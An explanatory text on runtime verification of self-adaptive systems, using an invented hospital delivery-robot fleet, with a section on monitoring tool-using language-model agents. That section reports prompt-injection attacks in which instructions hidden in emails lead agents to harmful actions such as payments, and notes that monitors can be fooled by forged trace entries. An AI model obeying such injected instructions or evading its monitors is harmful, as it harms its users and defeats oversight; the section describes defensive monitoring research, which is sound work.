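Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a common language for properties about the order of events. It adds a few operators to the ordinary *and* (∧), *or* (∨), *not* (¬) and *if … then* (→):

- G *p* ("always"): *p* holds now and at every later point.
- F *p* ("eventually"): *p* holds now or at some later point.
- X *p* ("next"): *p* holds at the next point.
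- *p* U *q* ("until"): *q* holds at some point, and *p* holds at every point before that.

Many authors write □ for G and ◇ for F. The "until" formula *locked* U *identified* means that a robot's drawer stays locked until a nurse identifies herself, and that she eventually does.

Leaving out its time limit, R3 becomes:

G(*accepted* → F(*delivered* ∨ *alerted*))

At every point, if the fleet accepts a request, then a delivery or an alert follows eventually. LTL describes order but has no clock, so it cannot express the 15 minutes. Metric temporal logic (MTL) adds time limits to the operators:

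G(*accepted* → F≤15 min(*delivered* ∨ *alerted*))

This is R3 for a single request. To cover all requests, the monitoring software treats the formula as a template. It starts a new copy for each request number and closes it once the outcome is known. Schirmer warns that a template can need unlimited memory if nothing limits the number of open copies. R3 limits that number because no copy stays open longer than 15 minutes.

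R1 needs a different kind of language, since LTL cannot count deliveries and calculate a percentage. Languages such as RTLola, which Schirmer uses for drones, treat the data as streams of numbers and calculate new streams from them. R1 needs only two running counts, one of all deliveries and one of on-time deliveries. Some other statistics are harder to monitor live. A program can update an average from a total and a count, but for an exact median it may have to store every value. This restriction matters much less when engineers analyse a log afterwards, because they can go through it as often as they like.

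### From a formula to a monitor

Software can turn the formula for R3 into a small state machine. A copy of this machine for one request works as follows:

1. When the fleet accepts the request, the machine enters the state *waiting* and starts a 15-minute timer.
2. If a delivery or an alert occurs, it enters the state *settled* and cancels the timer.
3. If the timer runs out first, it enters the state *violated*.

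The monitor needs the timer because a failure to deliver produces no event. A monitor that acted only on events from the robots would stay in *waiting* for as long as nothing happened, which is the situation R3 is meant to cover.

### True, false and not yet known

A monitor can observe only the execution so far. Its verdict is *true* if every possible continuation satisfies the property, *false* if none does, and *not yet known* otherwise.

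When the fleet accepts a request at 08:00, the verdict starts as "not yet known". If a robot delivers the load at 08:12, the verdict becomes "true". If 08:15 passes without a delivery or an alert, it becomes "false". A "true" or "false" verdict cannot change later.

R3 as a whole behaves differently because it covers every request the fleet will ever accept. Its verdict can never become "true" while the fleet is in service, since a robot might still fail a later request, and after a single failure it stays "false" permanently. This is logically correct but of little use to a ward sister, who learns only that something went wrong at some time in the past. Ferrando distinguishes a monitor that keeps a permanent record of violations from one that judges the current request using relevant history, and the hospital would want both.

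Some monitors subdivide the verdict "not yet known". In a scheme Schirmer describes, the verdict for a rule about requests and responses is "presumably false" while any request is outstanding and "presumably true" when none is. A screen in the hospital's control room would show "presumably false" for most of the day, so staff would need to know that it usually means a robot is on its way.

If the hospital assesses R1 each day and knows that there will be 400 deliveries that day, the verdict can become final before the day ends. R1 then allows 20 late deliveries. The verdict is "not yet known" until the 21st late delivery makes it "false" or the 380th on-time delivery makes it "true".

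### Requirements that no finite trace can settle

Suppose the contract said only that every request is eventually delivered:

G(*requested* → F *delivered*)

No finite trace can confirm or refute this requirement. Even if a nurse has waited three weeks for a package, the robot could still arrive tomorrow, and even if every package so far has arrived, the next one might not. A monitor for this requirement would therefore always report "not yet known".

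In the standard terminology, which Schirmer sets out, a finite trace is a *good prefix* if every continuation satisfies the property, a *bad prefix* if every continuation violates it, and an *ugly prefix* if no continuation, however long, would settle whether the property holds. A property is monitorable if it has no ugly prefixes, because a definite verdict then always remains possible. Every finite trace is an ugly prefix for "every request is eventually delivered", so that property is not monitorable.

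A property can be monitorable even if it can only be confirmed or only be refuted. For example, "No robot ever enters the operating theatre" can only be refuted, which takes one entry, while "Some robot eventually visits the new ward" can only be confirmed, which takes one visit.

With a deadline, the monitor can detect every violation of the delivery requirement. If the limit is 15 minutes and a request is still open after that, the execution so far is a bad prefix, and the monitor can report the violation immediately. It still can't confirm that the requirement will always hold. Adding a deadline also changes the requirement, because a package that arrives after 16 minutes satisfies the original but violates the new one. Someone who knows the wards therefore has to choose the limit.

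### How close the robot came to a violation

Signal temporal logic (STL) applies temporal operators to quantities that vary over time, such as distance and speed. It comes with a robustness score, which is positive if the behaviour satisfied the property and negative if it violated it. The size of the score is the margin, so unlike a verdict of "true", it shows whether a robot kept well within a limit or barely met it. According to Schirmer, three research groups arrived at the idea independently.

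To calculate the score for R2, let *d* be the distance to the nearest person in metres and *v* the robot's speed in metres per second. R2 requires that, at every moment, either the person is more than 1 m away or the speed is at most 0.5 m/s. The score follows from this sentence piece by piece:

1. The margin for "more than 1 m away" is *d* − 1.
2. The margin for "at most 0.5 m/s" is 0.5 − *v*.
3. For "either … or", take the larger of the two, because one of them is enough.
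4. For "at every moment", take the smallest result over time, because one failure is enough to break the rule.

The score is therefore:

ρ = min over time of max(*d* − 1, 0.5 − *v*)

Three invented readings give:

| *d* (m) | *v* (m/s) | *d* − 1 | 0.5 − *v* | Larger value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

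In the first reading, the robot is fast but nobody is near. In the second, someone is near and the robot is just slow enough. In the third, it is too fast. The smallest value is −0.1, so the robot has violated R2.

Step 3 is flawed because it compares a distance in metres with a speed in metres per second. If the developer measured distance in centimetres, the first column of margins would grow a hundredfold and the scores would change, even though the robot had behaved the same way. Rescaling by positive factors never changes a score's sign, so the verdict stays the same, but it can change the size of the margin and which moment counts as the worst.

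One sensible choice is to divide each margin by the typical error of its sensor. Suppose the robots measure distance to within 0.2 m and speed to within 0.02 m/s. The three values become 5, 2.5 and −1. The violation now looks less certain because, although the speed was five typical errors over its limit, the distance was only one typical error under its limit, and the person may really have been 1 m away.

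Robustness scores are particularly useful for a system that changes every night. If the lowest daily score for R2 were 0.2 on Monday, 0.12 on Tuesday and 0.05 on Wednesday, a true-or-false monitor would report no violations. The falling scores would give the developer a reason to look at the new policies before Thursday. However, because the score is a minimum, it is the same whether the robot came close to the limit for a tenth of a second or for an hour.

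### Changing a property without losing the history

When a requirement changes, the simple method is to delete the old monitor and start a new one, but the new one has no record of what was already under way. If the hospital replaced its R3 monitor at noon, the new monitor would have no open copy for a request accepted at 11:50, so it would not report a violation if the robot lost that package.

Carwehl, Vogel and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Verification of Self-Adaptive Systems with Changing Requirements*, developed a method that alters the monitor in place. Their example is a body sensor network, in which sensors worn by a patient send readings to a central hub. In each cycle, the hub requests data, and the thermometer and then the pulse sensor must reply within set times. The monitor is a state machine with separate states for a cycle that has not started, has started, is waiting for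 the thermometer, or is waiting for the pulse sensor, and one for an error.

Five adaptation patterns specify how to change the state machine and what to do with its current state. Carwehl and colleagues applied them to the network one after another:

| Pattern | Change in the sensor network | Effect on the recorded progress |
|---|---|---|
| Add a response | A glucose sensor must reply last | The monitor keeps its place and expects one more reply |
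| Change a time limit | Two seconds become three | The monitor keeps its place and resets its timers |
| Remove a response | The thermometer is no longer needed | If the monitor was waiting for the thermometer, it moves on to the next sensor |
| Change an event | The scheduler requests the data instead of the hub | The monitor keeps its place and reacts to the new event |
| Split the chain | The order of replies no longer matters | Each sensor gets its own monitor, and those that have replied count as finished |

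A change might arrive while the monitor is processing an event, so the software puts the change in the same queue as the events. The monitor checks earlier events against the old property, then switches to the new one for later events. A person still decides which requirements have changed and how. Carwehl and colleagues think that fully automating this decision would be difficult and possibly undesirable.

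They tested the method on an Arduino Mega, a small 16 MHz computer with 8 KB of working memory. Changing a monitor in place took 1.01 milliseconds on average, and replacing it took 5.11. The monitors used between 355 and 1,136 bytes each. Saving four milliseconds hardly matters in most applications. Preserving the monitor's state matters more, because a replacement would wait for the next cycle to begin and leave the current one unchecked.

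The evidence for correctness is less complete. The monitors classified all 180 test traces correctly, but the property stayed fixed in every test. Carwehl and colleagues had no independent record of the right answers for changing properties, so they demonstrated the five changes on a single requirement and argued that the results made sense.

They also acknowledge that a formal requirement might not match what stakeholders intended. Their own example can be read in two ways. In the description, the developer requires both sensors to respond within two seconds. In the formula, a second two-second period begins when the thermometer replies, so a pulse reading could arrive almost four seconds after the request and still satisfy the property. Perhaps they meant two seconds for each sensor, but the description's wording doesn't make this clear.

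Changing a deadline raises a similar question in the invented hospital. Suppose the limit in R3 drops from 15 to 12 minutes at noon, when one request has been open for 13 minutes. Carwehl and colleagues note that changing a time limit can cause an immediate violation, as it would here if the new limit applied to open requests. The hospital may prefer to judge each request by the limit in force when the fleet accepted it. Both rules are easy to program, but the requirement has to specify which one applies.

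### Monitors for agents built on language models

In an agent built on a language model, the model decides which tools to use, for instance to send an email, pay a bill or delete a file. The agent's trace contains the user's messages, the model's replies, the tool calls and their results. A monitor mostly cannot observe the model's reasoning. Ferrando's earlier paper *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025) points out that a monitor has only the outputs and a few internal signals, such as word probabilities, so it must work with incomplete information.

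AgenticRV, software that Ferrando built in 2026, only observes some of these visible events, but others are requests that it holds until the monitors return a verdict. For example, it can hold a tool call, but it can only observe a progress report from another company's agent. Events also differ in how far they can be trusted. If the model writes that a manager has approved a payment, that isn't evidence of approval. The approval has to come from a component that the model doesn't control.

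Different rules need different formalisms:

| Rule | Suitable formalism |
|---|---|
| Approval must come before deletion | Temporal logic about past events |
| A payment may go only to a payee already in the account records | First-order temporal logic, which can compare names and account numbers across events |
| Consent must be less than 24 hours old | Metric temporal logic, with reliable timestamps |
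| Average spending must stay below a limit | A stream language such as RTLola |
| A report must not contain a password | An ordinary program that examines the text |

Ferrando combined two monitors in a test with an agent that repairs computer faults. The first, a temporal monitor, required a recent approval and a recent backup point before any repair, and rejected reports marked as secret. The second checked the destination and text of outgoing reports. The test used 34 scripted tool requests, six of them unsafe. Each monitor alone missed two of the unsafe requests, but together they rejected all six and none of the 28 safe ones.

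A second test shows that the monitors' accuracy depends on the choice of events. It contained eight requests to send a report, six of them unsafe, and each report needed approval for the incident it described. With full information, the monitors made no mistakes. When Ferrando removed the incident numbers, approval for one incident counted for another and an unsafe report went out. When he removed the approval events, the monitors rejected both safe reports. He wrote the inputs for these tests himself, so the results show that the mechanism works but not how often it would make errors with real agents.

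Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, report rates from runs that other researchers had recorded. They wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before one type of risky action: destroying something, switching off a protection, committing money, sending data out or operating a device. They then replayed three collections of these runs through monitors, without running any agent again.

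| Recordings | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: instructions hidden in emails and other data, runs of GPT-4o | 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks | 29.3% of 123 |
| STAC: harmless-looking steps that lead to a harmful one | 71.8% of 483 | No harmless runs in the set |
| R-Judge: agent records that people labelled safe or unsafe | 23.6% of 301 | 16.3% of 270 |

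A monitor that flags nearly three in ten harmless runs would be exhausting to use, especially since real attacks are presumably rare. If one run in a hundred were a successful attack and the AgentDojo rates applied, only about 2% of the alarms would be genuine. Kekatos and colleagues consider the general rules suitable for selecting runs for human review but not for blocking actions automatically.

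Most of this comes from the test data rather than the logic. In AgentDojo, users write one message at the start and never reply, so nobody can approve anything during a run. The rule "no payment without approval" then amounts to "no payment", which any list of forbidden words would enforce equally well. In τ-bench, users talk with the agent throughout, and in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs the user gives permission before the agent changes something. Kekatos and colleagues couldn't measure detection on τ-bench because it contains no labelled attacks.

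Rules that check an action against earlier events do somewhat better when the trace records those events. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the general rule about money flagged 79.2% of successful attacks and 44.0% of harmless runs. A more specific rule, which flagged only payments to payees that had never appeared in the account data, caught 70.0% of the attacks and flagged 24.0% of harmless runs. Both percentages for harmless runs come from only 25 runs, but the specific rule also raised 75 fewer false alarms than the general one across 700 harmless banking runs by various models, so the direction is clear. The specific rule depends on reliable records, because an attacker who can write to the trace can make a payee look familiar.

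Most of the unsafe cases in R-Judge consist of harmful text, such as bad advice or a leaked secret. Even with better records, a monitor that checks only the order and type of actions could not detect these cases.

Timing also matters, because an alarm is of limited use after the harm is done. In 52.4% of AgentDojo's successful attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, typically one call earlier. In another 17.7%, a rule fired only at that call, which a system that holds requests back could still have stopped.

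The recordings behind the AgentDojo figures come from a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Across the 22 models in the collection, detection ranged from 48.4% to 91.7% and false alarms from 16.7% to 34.8%, so the GPT-4o rates may not hold for a current agent. Dantas and colleagues rank runtime monitoring as the most mature way to enforce rules on such agents, but they also find that its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences.

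### Missing events, noisy sensors and overhead

Kekatos and colleagues checked their STAC results with several monitoring programs, including one with a machine-checked proof of correctness, and all flagged the same 347 runs. The errors they found were in how their software prepared the events. It recognised approvals by fragments of tool names, and because one fragment, "ack", also occurs in "Slack", the name of a messaging service, it counted ordinary messaging tools as approvals. After they corrected this and a similar error, detection on AgentDojo rose from 61.6% to 70.1%. Comparing monitors can't reveal such errors, because they all read the same faulty events.

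If the message about a delivery is lost, R3's timer runs out and the monitor reports a violation that never happened. Staff will notice the error because the package is there. But if the message about an acceptance is lost, no copy of the monitor starts, so a forgotten request never appears in the verdicts. Numbering the messages consecutively helps in both cases, because a gap reveals the loss. Ferrando's software marks a monitor as out of step after such a gap. The verdict should then be "cannot be determined". Staff must be able to tell this apart from "not yet known", because waiting will not resolve a verdict that cannot be determined.

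Deliberate filtering can have similar effects. Ferrando's temporal monitor measured an approval's age in steps and accepted approvals up to six steps old. If an engineer filtered out routine diagnostic events as irrelevant, fewer steps would separate the approval from the repair, and the monitor could accept an outdated approval.

Engineers also have to decide what the monitor should do when a sensor reading is missing. One of Schirmer's examples raises an alarm if a drone's average altitude changes by more than five metres from one second to the next, and uses zero when no reading arrives. A one-second gap in the data would make a drone flying steadily at 100 m appear to drop to the ground and then jump back up, triggering an alarm each time. For R2, treating a missing distance reading as "nobody near" would be more dangerous, because the robustness score would be high when the robot couldn't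 tell whether anyone was near.

Noise tends to cause false alarms when a rule contains "always". Suppose the sensor has the same made-up distance error of 0.2 m as before, and that errors are independent and normally distributed. A robot drives at 0.9 m/s past a person who stays 1.2 m away, which R2 permits. Each reading has a 16% chance of placing the person within 1 m. Over ten readings, the chance of at least one such error is 82%, so the monitor will probably report a false violation. Requiring three such readings in a row would reduce the chance of a false alarm to about 3%, but the monitor would miss any real violation that lasted for only one or two readings. Real sensor errors are often not independent. For example, a dirty lens can distort every reading in the same direction, and then repeated readings don't help.

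Monitoring overhead delays verdicts and, in bad cases, causes events to be lost. Carwehl and colleagues measured 0.13 milliseconds for one monitor to process one event, which is fast enough for a thousand events a second. Ten such monitors taking turns on the same small computer would need 1.3 milliseconds per event. At a thousand events a second, the queue would grow by about 230 events per second, and an event arriving after one minute would wait 18 seconds for its verdicts. Once the queue was full, the computer would start to drop events, with the effects described above. Ten of the largest monitors they measured would not even fit in 8 KB of memory, which holds at most seven.

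Monitoring software rarely limits the speed of agents built on language models. In Ferrando's measurements, a guarded tool call took 0.30 milliseconds without monitors, 0.57 with one and 1.17 with eight. The monitors in this test returned an answer without calculating anything, so real ones would take longer. Even so, a few milliseconds are small beside the seconds that a language model often takes to choose its next action. A robot that has to slow down for a patient has much less time, and the monitor for R2 must finish between one sensor reading and the next.

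## Checking each adaptation before and after it takes effect

A monitor can detect that a new route policy breaks R1 only after some deliveries have been late. The invented hospital's policy changes at a known hour, so the developer can also examine each version before any robot uses it, predict its performance, and compare the prediction with the next day's results.

### One change on its way through the loop

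Tamura and colleagues add a runtime validator and verifier to the adaptation loop. It checks the planner's plans before or after the executor carries them out, depending on the property being checked.

Suppose Tuesday night's retraining produces a policy that sends robots to the far ward along a service corridor. Before the change, software can use the plan alone to check that robots can still reach every ward, no route crosses the operating theatre, and every robot will have the same map. But the plan doesn't include the linen trolleys that block the corridor at eight in the morning, so someone has to measure their effect after the change.

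Tamura and colleagues divide the checks for their online shop in the same way. Adding or removing components must leave a valid structure, with every component correctly connected. They check this on the plan, because an invalid structure could make the shop fail. They measure the changed system to find out whether it processes orders fast enough. For safety-critical systems, they also want to check beforehand that the adaptation will not take the system out of its viability zone. That check is a prediction and can be wrong if the model behind it is wrong.

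Tavčar and Horváth (2020), in *How Can a Smart Cyber-Physical System Validate Its Run-Time Adaptation Actions*, propose a similar scheme with four stages:

1. *Planning*: the system works out all the settings needed for the change.
2. *Verification before the change*: it simulates the plan with current readings, and approves the plan if the results agree with the purpose of the change and with the system's policy.
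3. *Execution*: it makes the change in small steps while monitoring continues. If a reading leaves its allowed range, the system goes back or switches to a safe mode.
4. *Validation after the change*: it compares the simulation's prediction with the measurements. A small difference supports the model, and a large one becomes a new example for correcting it.

"Validation" in the fourth stage has its modelling sense: it tests whether the model was accurate, not whether nurses can rely on the robots.

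Tavčar and Horváth illustrate the scheme with a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room, but they report no experiment. The robot plans a path, checks for obstacles, cleans, and compares its map with what it measured. It can also add a rule to its own reasoning, try it for several hours of cleaning, and delete it if the results are poor. They argue that the earlier rules stay valid when a rule is added, so the checks can focus on the new one, but this is doubtful when rules interact. In a SLEEC rule, for example, a new exception at the end of the list overrides all the earlier ones.

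They also state that the scheme should not be used in systems where a single setting could cause a catastrophe that even the safe mode could not stop. The scheme requires small steps, which nightly retraining doesn't guarantee. One night's training could change a single route or most of them, so the developer would have to limit how much can change each night.

A checker can also correct the adaptation mechanism. Sayre (2017), in *A Runtime Verification and Validation Framework for Self-Adaptive Software*, built a second feedback loop around the first. The first loop added servers to a purchasing website when demand rose and removed them when it fell. The second monitored two competing goals, customer satisfaction and low cost, and intervened when the first loop violated one of them. Sayre found that the second loop improved performance even with simple, fixed rules. The experiment covered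 only one application, and a website can tolerate a bad correction more easily than a hospital system can.

### Completing the change or keeping the old version

*Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Cheng, Eder and colleagues, 2015) stresses that requirements must hold before, during and after an adaptation. Engineers can easily overlook the transition itself. For example, if a new policy reverses a one-way corridor and only half the robots receive it, robots will meet head-on, even though each policy is safe on its own.

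Tamura and colleagues therefore want adaptation to be atomic: either it finishes successfully, or it fails and leaves the target system in its previous safe state. They consider this hard to guarantee, partly because the planner and the executor may have to cooperate. For the invented fleet, the developer could borrow a procedure from databases, known as two-phase commit:

1. Each robot stores the new policy beside the old one and continues to use the old one.
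2. Each robot confirms that its copy is complete and that it has no delivery in progress.
3. If every robot confirms, a server orders all of them to switch. If any robot fails to confirm in time, they all keep the old policy.

A robot that loses its connection after confirming can't tell which decision the server made, so it should stay parked until it receives that decision. The procedure also works only for software. A robot halfway into a lift can't return to its previous state by deleting a file, so the second step requires it to be idle.

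The change must also preserve the system's stored information. Suppose the old map treats the third floor as one zone and the new map divides it into east and west. A stored warning that "the third floor is blocked" must become a warning about the east, the west or both. If the installer drops it, robots will drive into the obstruction. Tamura and colleagues call for the system to check this translation from the old structure to the new one, and to save the result so that it survives a crash.

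They also expect the target system to keep working when a check fails or the adaptation mechanism is unavailable. If the checker rejects Tuesday's policy at 4 a.m., the robots should still be delivering medicines under Monday's policy at 6 a.m. Withdrawing a policy that robots are already using is harder and belongs in the discussion of responses to failure.

### Recomputing a requirement from a model

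Some requirements concern probabilities, such as how often a system completes its task. *Self-Adaptive Software Needs Quantitative Verification at Runtime* (Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues, 2012) describes a system that keeps a Markov model of itself and its surroundings. The model is a set of states and the probabilities of moving between them, which depend only on the current state. The system updates these probabilities from observation and recalculates whether its requirements hold. If they don't, it looks for a configuration whose model satisfies them.

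Their example is a medical-assistance system that analyses a patient's data and, depending on the result, changes the medication, sends an alarm or does nothing. The patient can also request an alarm directly. One requirement limits the probability that an analysis is followed by a failed alarm, which is:

P = (1 − *y*) × 0.12 × *x*

Here *y* is the failure rate of the analysis service, *x* is the failure rate of the alarm service, and 0.12 is the probability that a completed analysis calls for an alarm. With made-up failure rates of 2% for the analysis and 1% for the alarm, P is about 0.12%. If the alarm's failure rate rises to 5%, P rises to about 0.59%.

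The model can reveal a problem before the situation covered by the requirement occurs. Suppose several patients press the alarm button without a preceding analysis, and the alarm fails. These failures raise the estimate of *x*, and therefore P. Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues call this a predicted violation, or a detected violation if the failed alarm did follow an analysis.

The invented hospital can use the same method for an additional requirement:

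- R4: at least 95% of accepted requests eventually end in a delivery.

Each attempt at a delivery has three possible outcomes. It succeeds with probability *p*, leads to another attempt with probability *q*, or ends with the robot abandoning the request with probability *f*. These add up to 1. Let D be the probability of eventual delivery. A request succeeds either at once or after a retry, which puts it back where it started:

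D = *p* + *q*D

Solving for D gives *p*/(1 − *q*), which equals *p*/(*p* + *f*). Retries drop out of the result because they only delay the final outcome.

At release, the probabilities of success, retry and abandonment are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, so D is 0.90/0.92, or 97.8%. After a night's retraining, the developer observes 300 attempts: 237 successes, 45 retries and 18 abandonments. The new estimates are 0.79, 0.15 and 0.06, so D is 0.79/0.85, or 92.9%, and the new policy fails R4.

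Of the 300 attempts, 255 ended a request, and 237 of those were deliveries, so simple counting also gives 92.9%. The model is more useful for questions on which there are no data yet. For example, the developer might consider abandoning every request after two failed attempts, so that robots are free for other work. The probability of delivery would then be *p* + *qp*, or 0.79 + 0.15 × 0.79, which is 90.9%. The developer can reject this plan without trying it.

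The verdict on R4 is also less certain than the calculation suggests. The developer can be confident that the service has become worse since release, but only fairly confident that it now delivers less than 95% of requests. A policy that truly delivered 95% would have 18 or more abandonments among 255 requests about one time in eleven, while a policy as good as the one at release would have that many less than once in ten thousand.

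Another weakness is the assumption that probabilities depend only on the current state. If a robot fails because a lift is broken, its next attempt will probably fail too. Suppose the first attempt has the release probabilities, but later attempts succeed with probability 0.5, lead to another retry with probability 0.3 and end in abandonment with probability 0.2. The probability of eventual delivery is then 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.5/0.7, or 95.7% instead of 97.8%. Once engineers notice the difference, they can correct the model by giving retries their own state.

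Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues write that quantitative verification provides "irrefutable proof" that the selected reconfiguration steps are correct, but the proof is about a model of the system and is only as reliable as that model.

### Costs and case studies

Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues used the approach to manage power, allocate resources in data centres and choose among competing online services. They ran the calculations with a program called PRISM and found the overheads acceptable for small and medium-sized systems. *Dynamic QoS Management and Optimisation in Service-Based Systems* (2011) reports simulations and experiments with a working system for remote medical assistance. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017) applies similar models to the sensors of an unmanned underwater vehicle and links the results to an assurance case.

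Gerasimou, Calinescu and Banks later judged the method less favourably. In *Efficient Runtime Quantitative Verification Using Caching, Lookahead and Nearly-Optimal Reconfiguration*, they wrote that it often responds too slowly or uses too many resources for real adaptive systems. They propose storing recent results for reuse, calculating responses to likely changes in advance, and accepting a nearly optimal configuration instead of examining every one. Tamura and colleagues similarly suggest using spare time to check the states likely to follow the current one, so that the answer is ready when the system needs it.

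An incremental method by Kwiatkowska, Parker and Qu recalculates only the parts of a model that a change affects. According to Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues, it reduced verification time by up to two orders of magnitude. The reduction depends on where the change occurs, so verification is not guaranteed to finish within a fixed time.

In *Supporting Self-adaptation via Quantitative Verification and Sensitivity Analysis at Run Time*, Filieri, Tamburrelli and Ghezzi moved most of the verification work to design time. Their software, WM, takes a model in which some probabilities are left as symbols and derives a formula for the requirement, such as *p*/(*p* + *f*) in a very simple case. At run time, the system only has to substitute the latest values.

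The run-time speed tests used 128 randomly generated models with 50 to 500 states and about 40 changeable probabilities each. Evaluating the formula took nearly the same time at every size. PRISM and another established program, MRMC, were orders of magnitude slower and took longer as the models grew. Most of the computing time went into deriving the formulas beforehand. For models with 100 states and up to 45 changeable probabilities, this took WM up to five minutes, while a general-purpose algebra program needed more than four hours in the worst case. Random models allow a fair speed comparison, but real software may have a different structure.

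The method requires engineers to foresee which probabilities might change, those probabilities to be few, and the structure of the model to stay the same. If retrained robots began leaving packages at a neighbouring ward, there would be a fourth outcome that the model does not include. The program would still calculate *p*/(*p* + *f*) and report a plausible percentage, but that percentage would no longer answer the question in R4.

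Developers can also use a formula to find which probability affects the result most. Filieri and colleagues call this sensitivity analysis. For the invented policy at 92.9%, turning one abandonment in every hundred attempts into a retry would raise eventual delivery by about 1.1 percentage points. Turning one retry in every hundred attempts into an immediate success would raise it by less than 0.1. A developer who wants to meet R4 should therefore find out why robots give up. Reducing retries would help more with R1, because it would save time.

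### How old evidence can hide a change

Three hundred attempts are not many, so a developer may want to combine them with earlier data. Bayesian estimation does this by treating old evidence as if it were a certain number of additional observations. Gerasimou and Zhao (2026), in *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters*, give the standard formula. If the old estimate counts as *n*₀ observations and there are *n* new ones, then:

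new estimate = *n*₀/(*n*₀ + *n*) × old estimate + *n*/(*n*₀ + *n*) × observed frequency

The choice of *n*₀ can decide whether the invented policy passes:

| Weight of the release data | Successes | Retries | Abandonments | Eventual delivery | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 237 | 45 | 18 | 92.9% | Fail |
| 100 attempts (90, 8, 2) | 327 | 53 | 20 | 94.2% | Fail |
| 1,000 attempts (900, 80, 20) | 1,137 | 125 | 38 | 96.8% | False pass |

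The verdict changes from "fail" to "pass" once the release data are weighted as slightly more than 200 attempts. If they are weighted as 1,000, the estimate would not fall below 95% until the fleet had made nearly 1,500 attempts at the new rates. That would take about three days, but the next retraining replaces the policy after one day. If the software started from the release data again each morning, the check could pass every day even if every policy failed to meet the requirement.

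The arithmetic is correct in all three rows, but the last row wrongly applies observations of the release policy to the new one. Giving earlier observations a large weight would be reasonable for something that retraining doesn't affect, such as the failure rate of a drawer lock.

A system can also give observations less weight as they age. Calinescu, Johnson and Rafiq (2011) developed a method for this in *Using Observation Ageing to Improve Markovian Model Learning in QoS Engineering* and demonstrated it on scientific workflows whose probabilities change over time. Gradual ageing suits gradual changes, such as a battery wearing out. The hospital knows when its policy changes, so it can reduce the weight of all earlier attempts at that moment. Keeping a small weight for them would prevent the first two or three failures of the morning from dominating the estimate.

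Gerasimou and Zhao instead address how to obtain the initial probabilities. Experts often can't say how likely a robot is to move from one state of a model to another, but they may know how often it completes its task. In one example, a fruit-picking robot positions itself, tries to pick a fruit, and after a failure either tries again or gives up. Experts might know that 200 earlier missions had an 80% success rate and took 4.75 seconds on average. Gerasimou and Zhao's software, EPIK, searches for transition probabilities that fit this knowledge, then uses them to estimate something nobody recorded, such as energy use.

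One overall figure is often not enough for this. In the invented hospital, eventual delivery of 97.8% is consistent with the release probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, but also with 0.45, 0.54 and 0.01. The average number of attempts per request, 1/(*p* + *f*), is 1.09 in the first case and 2.17 in the second, so knowing this average as well would be enough to tell them apart. EPIK is used before deployment, and the developer would still have to decide how much to trust its estimates after each retraining.

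### Testing in the live system

Engineers can also test a system while people are using it. Tamura and colleagues use two terms from González and colleagues. Sensitivity is the degree to which tests interfere with the running system, and isolation refers to the techniques that counteract this interference.

Suppose the invented hospital's developer wants to know how the dispatch software copes with 30 urgent requests at once, and sends it 30 artificial requests for morphine. Without isolation, the pharmacy would start preparing packages, robots would set off to collect them, and real requests would wait. The developer has several ways to prevent this:

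- Run the test on a cloned copy of the dispatch software, so that the real list of requests doesn't change.
- Block the copy's messages to the pharmacy and the robots.
- Watch the computer's load, and postpone the test if real requests need the capacity.
- Schedule the test for a time when few people use the system.

Isolation makes a test safer but less realistic. A copy that sends no messages can't reveal that the pharmacy's computer rejects a new message format. A test drive at three in the morning doesn't show how a robot behaves in a corridor full of visitors. Engineers therefore have to decide which interactions a test needs and block only the others.

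Test deliveries can also distort the monitors' results. If 21 of the day's 400 deliveries are late, 94.75% are on time and the fleet fails R1. Adding 20 punctual test deliveries at night raises the figure to 399 out of 420, or exactly 95%. Test deliveries therefore need a label so that the monitor for R1 can exclude them. The monitor for R2 should include them, because a robot can hurt someone during a test as easily as at any other time.

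Tests need to change with the system. A test that requires a robot to reach the far ward by a particular lift will fail when that lift is closed for repairs, even if the robot sensibly takes another. The testing software could change the test to accept any available lift, or mark it as not applicable that day. It could also create tests for every corridor that the latest policy uses for the first time.

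As with the threshold for E1, the software must not set the standard for passing a test. It may change only the test's conditions, such as the route or the time of day. Tests based on past failures should stay in the collection, since retraining can bring back an old fault.

### Replay, shadow running and staged release

A learned route policy may contain millions of numbers, and an engineer can't tell from them how often deliveries will succeed. The three-outcome model for R4 describes a policy's results, so it needs data that a new policy has not yet produced. Developers can gather evidence in steps that each increase people's exposure to the new policy.

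In replay, the developer feeds recorded requests and sensor readings to the new policy and checks its choices. This quickly finds gross errors, such as a route through a locked door, but it gives much less information about delivery times. Suppose the new policy chooses the same route as the old one for 340 of yesterday's 400 requests. The log contains travel times for those 340 routes. For the other 60 requests, it contains only the time for the route the robot took, so the developer has to estimate the new route's time with a simulator.

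In shadow running, the new policy receives live data while the old one continues to drive the robots. The software records what the new policy would have done but doesn't carry it out. This can show whether the new policy responds fast enough and copes with current conditions, including ones that no recording contains. Shadow running is best at judging single decisions, because if the new policy would have turned left and the robot turns right, all later sensor data comes from somewhere the new policy would not have taken the robot.

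A staged release lets the new policy handle a small share of the real work, and increases the share if the results are good. The developer should assign requests to the two policies at random and compare their results from the same day. Otherwise, poor results caused by a busy visiting day could be blamed on the policy. Each robot should have one complete version, so that every installation is still all or nothing. The two versions must also be able to share the corridors, so a policy that reverses a one-way corridor can't go through a staged release.

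Small stages provide little evidence about R4. If the new policy handles a tenth of the invented hospital's work, it receives about 40 requests a day. Forty deliveries without an abandonment would rule out, with 95% confidence, only abandonment rates above about 7%. To rule out rates above 5%, the developer would need 59 deliveries in a row without an abandonment. Even a policy as good as the one at release would manage that only 27% of the time, so this rule would reject most good policies.

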